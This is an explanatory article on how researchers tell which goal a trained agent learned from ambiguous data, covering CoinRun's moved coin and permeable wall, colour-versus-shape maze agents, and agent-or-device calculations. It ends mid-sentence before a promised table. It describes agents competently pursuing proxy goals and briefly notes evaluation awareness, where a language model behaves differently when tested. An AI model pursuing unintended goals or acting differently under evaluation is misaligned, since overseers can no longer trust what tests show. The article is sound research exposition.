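# Methods for identifying which goal a model learned from ambiguous training data

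## How one training set can fit several goals

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from training, which often leaves open what goal they should pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent (here, a program that chooses the moves) starts at the left of each level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent would collect the full reward in every level whether it headed for the coin or just headed right.

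The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the model to pursue, such as reaching the coin in CoinRun. A *proxy goal* is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training, such as moving right. If the model is trained on labelled examples, a proxy goal is one that fits the same labels. Training data are *ambiguous* when two or more candidate goals fit them equally well. The *learned goal* is the goal that best explains what a competent model does across situations, including ones unlike its training.

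This definition of the learned goal concerns behaviour only. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished the "behavioral objective", which a system's behaviour appears to optimise, from an objective that the system represents internally and uses to search for good actions. A model can have a behavioural objective without an internal one. They also pointed out that any system can trivially be assigned a behavioural objective, since a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Attributing a goal to a model is useful only when the goal predicts something, such as where the agent will run in a new level.

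### Wrong goal or lost skill

Moving the coin tests what a CoinRun agent has learned. It creates a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it encounters later. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level, and it got past the obstacles as well as before. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a model stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. If the agent had fallen into the first pit, that would have been a *capability failure*, in which a model no longer acts competently towards any goal.

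The two failures can have very different consequences. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. It trained alongside an expert bot that visited them in the correct order. When the experimenters flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and accumulated negative reward, even though its inputs included the reward it was receiving. An agent acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

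Langosco and colleagues also turned the distinction into a calculation. They compute how probable a recorded path through the environment is if it came from an "agent", which pursues some goal from a list of possible goals, and if it came from a "device", which follows a fixed rule with no goal. The case counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and the agent explanation is more probable. In a grid world small enough for exact computation, a policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and it is hard to decide which possible goals to list and how to weight them. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't require this calculation, but it adds the condition that the model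 must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it do the task well.

In *goal misspecification*, the goal that developers give a model is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes this from goal misgeneralization, in which the model learns the wrong general lesson from its training, and gives the coin agent as an example of misgeneralization. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, so the reward did not distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end.

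### The set of near-optimal rules

It might seem that more training levels would settle the matter. They would not, if they are levels of the same kind, and a definition from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, makes the reason plain. Take a class F of rules that map inputs to outputs, and let L(f) be the loss of rule f, its average error over the distribution that supplies the training data. The near-optimal set at tolerance ε is then

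F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε },

that is, every rule whose training loss is at most ε. Their running example has photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule that looks at the animal and a rule that looks at the background both reach perfect accuracy, so both belong to the set, even for ε = 0.

More data from the same distribution won't distinguish the two rules, because it adds more cows on grass and more camels on sand, which both rules label correctly. Testing on held-out data, the usual safeguard, fails for the same reason. Every rule in the set already does well over the whole distribution, so two of them can rarely disagree on examples drawn from it. If two classifiers each err on at most one image in a hundred, they can differ on at most two in a hundred. A single photograph of a cow in a desert would distinguish the rules, because they would label it differently.

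D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). They found that underspecification is common in modern machine learning, and noted that practitioners often treat such predictors as interchangeable.

Training data can be ambiguous even when some examples distinguish the possible goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. If the cheese lies elsewhere in one maze out of a hundred, and the return from a maze runs from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible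 average return may therefore stop at this policy. More data of the same kind would carry some information about the intended goal, but the penalty for ignoring it is too small to matter at that tolerance.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world with apples, monsters and shields. Only apples earned reward, and shields protected the agent from monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so "collect shields whenever possible" did almost as well as "collect shields while there are monsters". In episodes of 200 steps, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, but it favored shields less strongly than an agent whose only goal was to collect them. The learned goal lay somewhere between the two obvious candidates, so testing a model against a short list of candidate goals may miss the one it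 learned.

The problem also occurs outside games. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten example dialogues about evaluating sums, each with exactly two unknown variables. Given 6 + 2, the model output "What's 6?" The ten examples fit the goals "ask for the values you lack, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer" equally well.

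### Two kinds of unidentifiability

Researchers encountered the same problem earlier in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) splits the problem into two parts.

*Representational unidentifiability* occurs when different reward functions always lead to the same behaviour. For example, if four states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An agent acts the same way under both sets of rewards in every possible environment, so no experiment can tell them apart, and there is no practical need to. Amin and Singh also include in this category a reward that is the same everywhere. It makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out.

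*Experimental unidentifiability* occurs when reward functions lead to different behaviour only in situations that nobody has yet observed. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to a square x. This could be because only x is rewarding, or because another square, y, carries a smaller reward and lies on a shortest path to x. Adding walls can distinguish these explanations. If x is now eleven steps away and y is four, and the agent settles for y, then y must be worth something to it. Langosco and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as a form of experimental unidentifiability. The remedy is a *discriminating test*, a situation built so that the candidate goals call for different actions. Amin and Singh prove that, under suitable conditions, well-chosen environments remove this kind of ambiguity completely.

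Their analysis assumes that the agent knows how its world works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, drop that assumption and find a further ambiguity, which remains even when the goal is known. They imagine a medical AI that picks one of two treatments to maximise a patient's outcome. Two causal models of the illness agree on everything observable among its present patients, but they differ for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. For those patients, the two treatments have expected outcomes of 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other. Two AIs with the same goal and the same record of past behaviour would therefore choose opposite treatments if each relied on a different model. So a surprising choice in a new situation does not by itself prove that an AI has a different goal,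 because the choice may come from a different belief about the world.

### Five missed coins

How much can a discriminating test establish? Langosco and colleagues write the probability of a goal, given observed behaviour, as proportional to the prior probability of the goal times the probability of that behaviour under it. For two goals this gives the odds form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

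Suppose the prior odds that an agent learned "get the coin" rather than "move right" are 1 to 1, and that an agent with either goal reaches the coin in a training level with probability 0.95. Each success multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.95 = 1, so they are still 1 to 1 after ten thousand successes.

Now move the coin. A coin-seeker misses it with probability 0.1, because it sometimes comes to grief on the way. A right-mover misses it with probability 0.7 (not 1, since the coin will sometimes lie in its path). Each miss multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. After five misses in five separate levels, treated as independent, the odds are

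(1/7)^5 = 1 to 16,807

against coin-seeking. Even a designer who began at 1,000 to 1 in favour of coin-seeking would end at about 1 to 17.

A third candidate goal is "go to the end wall". An agent with this goal also misses a moved coin with probability 0.7, so the likelihood ratio between it and "move right" is 1, and no number of misses can distinguish the two, just as the training levels could not. To distinguish them, a tester has to change the level again so that going to the wall and moving right require different actions. Langosco and colleagues did this by letting the agent pass through the wall. A fourth explanation is that the agent dies in the first pit and therefore misses every coin beyond it. A tester who counts only misses could mistake this capability failure for a proxy goal, so the tester also needs a record that the agent reached the end of the level.

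### What the data permit and what a model learned

Discussions of goal misgeneralization often conflate which goals fit the training data with which goal a particular model learned.

Much of the theory addresses only which goals are consistent with the training data. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals when both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. They prove that if the goals diverge badly in other situations, training in that environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's judgements to label code as correct or incorrect. Even if every training label is right, the model may have learned to predict either which code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on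 code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. The proof covers any training method that may return any agent that performs optimally in training. Real methods favour some of these agents over others, and the result gives no probability for either outcome. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise state that they characterise the possibility of misgeneralization and do not model the learning algorithm's biases.

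Those leanings, usually called *inductive bias*, largely determine which goal a model learns. Langosco and colleagues expect models to learn proxies that depend on simpler features than the intended goal, or that provide reward more often. Chance also affects the result. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) retrained maze agents with only the random seed changed, and the new agents did not all prefer the same object. A complete list of the goals that fit the training data therefore would not show which one a given model had learned, and even a well-established finding about one model may not hold for the next training run.

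The methods for identifying goals fall into four families, which do not all address the same question. Tests in altered environments, such as the moved coin, examine which goal a particular model learned. They often use *counterfactual variation*, which compares two situations that differ in one chosen feature to see whether the model's behaviour depends on that feature. Repeating these tests on models from many training runs also shows how often a training procedure produces each goal.

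A network with several output layers, called *heads*, can show some of the goals that the training data allow. Lee and colleagues train the heads to fit the same labels while disagreeing on new inputs. Each head that fits the labels has learned a rule consistent with the data. A separately trained model may have learned any of these rules, or one that no head found.

Researchers can also examine an individual model's internal activations. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that predicts a piece of information, such as the position of the cheese, from these activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model acts on it. *Steering* tests that directly by changing the activations while the network runs.

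Auditors of language models also try to find out what one particular model learned, using its answers, training data and internals together. Unlike the coin agent, a language model may recognise that somebody is testing it, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Its behaviour in a test may then differ from its behaviour in use.

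## CoinRun: moving the coin and opening the wall

CoinRun was designed to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have not played before. Under the rules in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), any collision with an obstacle kills the agent's character, and a level ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun to look for agents that stay skilful while pursuing the wrong goal. That paper was the first version of the 2022 study by Langosco and colleagues, who added several more tests. The tests rule out candidate goals one by one.

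The agent is a neural network that takes in one frame of the game at a time and has no memory, so each move depends only on the current image. The network has two heads: the *policy*, or actor, chooses the next move, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the critic's estimates to calculate whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. When the agent plays, the policy chooses moves without using those estimates. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end.

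### Missing the coin, and hitting it by accident

In the first test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach. They counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level, and as goal misgeneralization if it reached the end without getting the coin. For comparison, they also deliberately caused a capability failure by changing the contrast of the agent's input images.

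The agent mostly ran past the moved coin, but the raw count is hard to interpret because even an agent with no interest in the coin will sometimes run into it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, faced this problem when they repeated the experiment. They trained an agent on the same number of levels for the same number of steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent took the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right took the coin in 55.50% of levels.

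With 50,000 levels, a gap of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent had learned to pursue the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent was better than the script at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck, and so survived to run into more coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues used a different control, which counts how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. An agent can't be attracted to a coin it can't see, so the count gives the miss rate to expect from indifference alone. This is a better comparison than the script, which differs from the agent in skill as well as in interest. Their agent's rate of goal misgeneralization was somewhat below this baseline, so accident may not explain every coin the agent took, and a weak attraction to the coin remains possible. The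 two papers' scores are not comparable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scoring is quite different from the earlier paper's, and that one of that paper's authors confirmed the difference in baselines and considered the new scoring reasonable.

The agent's behaviour after it passes the coin is better evidence of its goal than the tally. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin sits in plain view behind it. An agent that wanted the coin would turn round if it could, but nothing in training required this agent to go back to the left for a reward, so it may not have learned how. If so, it needed little further training to learn. When Armstrong and colleagues tried to solve CoinRun with several reward hypotheses, they got an agent to go back for the coin after 100,000 further training steps, a two-thousandth of the original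 amount.

### A few random coins in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the training levels, then tested each agent on levels where the coin was always placed at random. Agents trained at 2% ran past the coin to the end of the level about a third as often as those trained at 0%. As this percentage rose, agents ignored the coin less often in the test, but capability failures became more common.

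The penalty behind this change was tiny. For example, the right-running agent of Armstrong and colleagues missed 41% of randomly placed coins. If only 2% of training levels have such coins, always running right loses at most 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8% of the available reward. A penalty that small can leave a proxy goal in place, as in the mouse example of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, but in CoinRun it was enough to change what PPO learned.

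Shah and colleagues reproduced the original result, then widened the range of coin positions in training. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins in the rest of the level.

These variants also check the moved-coin test. To be useful, the test must distinguish between agents, and it gives different results for agents whose training differed in a known way.

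### A wall the agent can walk through

The test with the moved coin gives evidence against "get the coin" but cannot separate "go to the end wall" from "move right", since either goal takes the agent past the coin to the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore let the agent pass through the wall. An agent whose goal is to reach the wall should stop there or come back after overshooting, while one whose goal is to move right should keep going.

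| Situation | "Get the coin" | "Go to the end wall" | "Move right" | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Takes the coin | Took the coin |
| Moved coin | Goes to the coin | Runs on to the wall | Runs on to the wall | Mostly ran on to the wall |
| Permeable wall | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall or returns to it | Goes through the wall | Went through it |

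The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through it every time. If those cases are independent, the true rate of stopping is probably below about 2.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for 0 out of 114).

The interpretation is a little less certain than the count. Langosco and colleagues infer a "move right" goal from the agent's failure to stay at the wall or return to it. But in training, the coin was right beside the wall and taking it ended the level, so the agent never had a chance to learn what to do after reaching the wall. An agent that was seeking the wall might also go through the opening, because it had never needed to stop. A policy of always pressing right, and jumping where needed, would produce the same record.

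### The critic values the wall

Langosco and colleagues also studied the same network's critic, using counterfactual variation. They compared its average output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The rise towards the end would not have meant much by itself, because a critic that tracked the coin perfectly would also give higher values near the end of a training level. The training algorithm discounts future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a guaranteed reward of 10 that is 100 steps away is worth 10 × 0.999^100, or about 9.05, and the risk of dying on the way lowers that further. Removing the coin distinguishes a critic that tracks the coin from one that tracks the wall.

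The experimenters also made attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the critic's output, and found that the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They are cautious about the maps because the sign of an effect was often hard to interpret, and they acknowledge that the coin might still matter somewhat.

The policy's behavior did not match the critic's value estimates. In a typical level with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent stood just to the left of the wall, but the agent walked on into states that the critic rated lower. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall and the policy to move right, which they call a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted, in all 114 cases, that the agent would stop at the wall.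 The mismatch also means that a policy could pursue a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the right values.

Later work also looked for signs that the policy represents the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it was uncertain. The agent asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it met a coin in the middle of a level. One interpretation they offer is that the agent realises there is no coin at the wall. A simpler one is that training levels ended there, so the agent had no practice in what comes next.

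Trinh and colleagues then trained a second policy, on the test levels, to decide when the expert should take over. When it received the game image, it called the expert in 11.4% of steps with a coin present and in none without one. When it received only the first agent's internal features, it called the expert in 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one, and it seemed to do so near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. This fits the critic's lack of response to the coin, but fits less well with the hint in the invisible-coin control that the coin attracts the agent. The evidence is also indirect, since the second policy may have failed to use coin information that the features contained. Other CoinRun networks do contain a feature that responds to coins.

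### Cheese in a corner, and too many keys

Two other environments show that the result extends beyond CoinRun. In Maze I, the agent was trained to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese at random positions, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned the proxy in both CoinRun and Maze I because following it takes only simple moves. Moving the cheese does not show whether the agent was heading for the corner as a place or just going up and right wherever the maze allowed it. The permeable wall addressed the same question in CoinRun. The other environment, a second maze, had no fixed position to learn and set colour against shape instead.

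In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys and earns reward only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half of the keys were worthless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

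The proxy here is a step toward the reward rather than a feature of the scenery, and it occurs more often than the reward does. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. "Collect every key, then open the chests" fits about as well. It even predicts that the agent will fruitlessly pursue the keys displayed in the inventory, if the agent mistakes them for real ones.

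### Does the agent have a goal at all?

"Move right" may be a poor candidate for a goal, since a simple reflex would produce the same run. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, devised the agent-or-device calculation that Langosco and colleagues adopted. For a trajectory τ, the record of what a system observed and did, it compares two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

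p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | d) dε

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R, each with a prior weight η_agt(R). For each one, the method assumes a player that makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The integral averages over all error rates from 0 to 1, so a clumsy pursuit of a goal still counts as a pursuit. The second sum runs over devices d, which are fixed rules from what the system has just observed to its next move, with errors handled in the same way. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

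P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. Any accessible square could be the goal. A device could see only the type of square ahead of it in the direction of its last move. They compared four kinds of trajectory. A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation.

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
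| Goal in its usual place, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New start, random moves unless it meets the memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is a small version of the Maze I failure, and the method correctly classes it as goal-directed. In the third row, the device description did no better than random guessing, since −log p for fifty random choices among four moves is 50 × ln 4, or about 69. The method classes this trajectory as a device only because the agent description did worse.

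The experimenters also used rules, not a trained network, to generate all four kinds of trajectory in imitation of the failures they had in mind. The list of possible goals was certain to contain the right one.

### What the list of goals decides

The verdict depends heavily on that list. Suppose that a system with four possible moves goes right ten times through open space, and that one goal on the list makes "right" the single best move each time. The formulas of Orseau and colleagues give this run a probability of 1/11 under that goal, and 3! × 10!/13!, or 1/286, under the device explanation, in which a single reflex is repeated ten times. If the list has four equally weighted goals and the other three contribute almost nothing, the run has a probability of 1/44 under the agent explanation, and the probability that the system is an agent is 0.87. If the list has 400 goals and still only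 one fits, the same run's probability under the agent explanation drops to 1/4,400, and the probability of an agent drops to 0.06. The drop would be smaller on a real grid, where several squares ahead would fit as goals.

Orseau and colleagues report a case in which the choice of model reverses the conclusion about whether a system is better described as an agent or a device. The system moves through their grid toward a magenta balloon, then turns toward a green one. If the agent description allows a change of goal, −log p is 30.3 for an agent and 64.5 for a device, which clearly favors the agent. If each agent must keep one goal throughout, the agent's figure rises to 92.1, which favors the device. Langosco and colleagues left out the version that allows changes because they didn't need it in their grid, but a tester might well want it for something like the agent in Keys and Chests.

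The calculation becomes intractable beyond a toy grid. To score a move against a goal, the tester must know which moves are best for that goal, which means solving the whole planning problem once for every goal on the list. Langosco and colleagues also call the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system made of several agents fits neither description well.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a later measure that may go further, scoring a system by how much better a goal predicts its choices than random guessing does. In the paper's example, cheese lies to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse heads towards it with probability 0.8. The best model of the mouse as an imperfect cheese-seeker predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that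 always heads towards the cheese scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues say their method may scale up with deep neural networks because it can search whole families of goals by gradient methods, but their own experiments are small. Researchers using the score would still need to move the coin, because two goals that predict the same moves in every recorded level get the same score.

### Goals that nobody listed

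The conclusion that the CoinRun agent learned to move right involves two steps. The first, that it did not learn to seek the coin, is well supported, because Shah and colleagues, Armstrong and colleagues, and Trinh and colleagues each trained their own agents and saw the same behaviour. The second, that it learned to move right instead, is based on the 114 times Langosco and colleagues' agent went through the wall.

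Neither step covers goals that the experimenters did not think to separate. Every CoinRun level starts at the left, so an agent that moves right also gets away from the start. A mirrored level, with the start at the right-hand end, would separate these two goals. If the agent kept running right into the nearest wall, that would be evidence for "move right", and if it ran left, that would be evidence for "get away from the start". If it did neither consistently, the tester would learn only that the mirrored level was too unfamiliar for it. Even after a clear result, other goals would still fit the agent's behaviour, and somebody would have to think of each one before building a level to rule it out.

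## Colour or shape: tests on over a thousand maze agents

In the Maze II experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at a random place in each maze, so position gave no clue to the goal. In the test mazes they replaced it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting cases in which the red line blocked the way. This is goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines but a success if they wanted yellow things, and nothing in the training mazes favours either reading.

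### What 102 choices can show

The 102 choices give a fair estimate of how this agent behaves, with a 95% confidence interval from about 82% to 94%. Estimating how often the same training would produce an agent that prefers the gem requires a sample of many trained agents, and these choices all come from one. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across multiple random *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random parts of a training run, such as the network's starting weights. But each run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor (GPU), so training many agents takes a lot of computing time. Even if five agents out of five took the gem, up to 45% of the agents that this training produces could behave differently (a 95% upper bound). If a hundred out of a hundred took it, that bound would fall to 3%.

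Ramanauskas and Şimşek found another problem when they reran the experiment with the original code. The game shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, so each square in the largest mazes is two or three pixels wide. The line vanished from the shrunken image about half the time, and the gem about a fifth of the time. If the two vanish independently, an agent with no preference that heads for whatever it can see would reach the gem first in about 65% of runs. The 89% result still points to a preference, but it should be compared with 65% rather than 50%.

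### A maze that trains an agent in forty minutes

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. Every maze was 5 × 5, so the shapes stayed visible, and had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours, because the original gem and line were slightly different yellows and the red line had a few yellow pixels. Training an agent now took 40 GPU minutes instead of 40 GPU hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

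They measured preference and capability separately. An agent's preference was the share of 1,000 unseen levels in which it reached a given object first. Its capability was its average episode length, about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. This average can mislead, since an agent that solves most levels in 4 steps but gets stuck in the rest might average 200. They rarely saw this happen.

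The tests used an invisible object to measure accidental contact, much as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so an agent with a full preference for one object would score about 80%. A score well above 80% suggests that the agent is avoiding the other object.

### Changing the colour of the line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line against the game's usual textured backgrounds, varying only the seed. Most stayed capable and strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in Maze II. Several were just as capable but had no preference.

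The experimenters then changed the colour of the line in the test. When the line was green, many agents preferred it to the yellow gem, while others still preferred the gem. When it was blue, some agents lost much of their skill.

This happens because the agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both. If the background contains blue, it can also use the gap the line leaves in the blue channel. A simple preference for yellow can't explain the result, since a green line is no more yellow than a red one.

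On a black background, an agent that relies on one channel would see the following:

| Objects in the maze | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Sees both, and the line has the familiar shape | Sees only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | Sees only the gem | Sees both, and the line has the familiar shape |
| Red line and green line | Sees only the red line | Sees only the green line |

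An agent that uses the green channel would therefore appear to prefer colour in the first test and shape in the second, though it follows the same rule in both.

To check this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. They suspected that red and green lines had given different results because the textures' colours are unevenly spread across the channels. On black, the results for the two colours were much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels.

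The account also predicts that agents which prefer the green line to the red line will prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the 100 agents gave an R² of 0.56, so the first preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the second. This is good support, though weaker than the experimenters expected. One exception, Agent-8894 (named for its seed), preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned something about shape as well.

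Another experiment went against the account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. Such a line appears in only one colour channel, so they expected no misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half pursued each, and the researchers could not explain why. A possible clue comes from their other tests, where agents with this training chose a red line over a green or blue one more than 80% of the time. This suggests that the agents were avoiding the green and blue lines, and the researchers wonder whether the agents mistook them for walls. A yellow line also appears in the green channel, so some agents may have avoided it for the same reason.

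### One agent in 512

Some agents behaved unlike all the others. To look for more of these outliers, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. White appears in all three channels, which gives an agent more ways to learn the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Agent-2505 was highly capable in every test and had no colour preference. Agent-9510 lost much of its skill when the maze contained two white lines, even though it had trained to reach a white line. Agent-2875 did worse than random when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

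Anyone who searches this many results for oddities will find some that are due to chance. One agent seemed to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its preferences were all between 45% and 50%, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek dismiss the pattern as chance. Agent-439's preference is too strong to dismiss in this way, since chance would shift a score from 1,000 levels by only a few percentage points. It is much less certain how often such agents arise, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

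If one training run in 500 produces an agent with a particular unusual preference, a tester would have to train about 1,500 agents for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. That would take 1,000 GPU hours in the simplified maze and 60,000 in the original, or nearly seven years on a single GPU. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible for frontier AI models.

A developer who tests a model and then uses that same model doesn't need to know how rare its preferences are. But if the developer retrains it, the new model may have a different goal and needs its own tests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite earlier work on the language model BERT, in which retrained copies differed on a test of gender bias, with some visible outliers.

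Averages can also hide such agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot the mean over several seeds with a band of one standard error, which suits their purpose of comparing training methods. But if 511 agents scored 0.8 and one scored 0.2, the mean would be 0.799. A plot with one dot per agent, like the one Ramanauskas and Şimşek used, would show the exception.

### Predicting preferences from training

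A new seed is about the smallest change a developer can make to a training run. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied a larger change, training an agent on one goal and then on another. They wanted to predict an agent's preferences from its *training pipeline*, the sequence of goals it trained on.

Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8 × 8 mazes. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 108 pipelines in all. For the prediction work, they added 190 pipelines with a distractor, an object that earned no reward, for a total of 298 agents.

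Every agent was tested on all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour and shapes that had never been part of a goal. Each agent was run for 100 episodes per pair to measure how often it reached each object first, or reached neither within 200 steps.

Before predicting these preferences, Brown and Young checked that they were coherent. They gave each object a score V for each agent, and modelled the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B as

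P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. This figure measures how well some of an agent's choices predict its others, without using its training history. The agents had trained only to reach one object at a time, so training did not require their choices between unfamiliar objects to be this consistent.

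To predict agents' preferences from the pipeline, Brown and Young devised a method called *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the real network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, which change during a simulated training run. The value of an object with features φ (its colour and shape) is φ · Sw. The matrix S, which is the same for all agents, describes how strongly each feature is learned and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. The higher an object's value, the more likely the simulated agent is to go to it.

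In each training stage, the method adjusts w to make the simulated agent reach its goal more often. An extra term of strength τ keeps the agent from becoming completely certain. Without distractors, the adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, which gives

w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The update is larger when the goal's value is further below 1/τ. If earlier training raised that value, for instance because the old goal was also red, the new stage makes a smaller update.

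The effect is easy to see with a blue cross. Using the values that Brown and Young fitted to their data, the formula gives these predictions for three pipelines:

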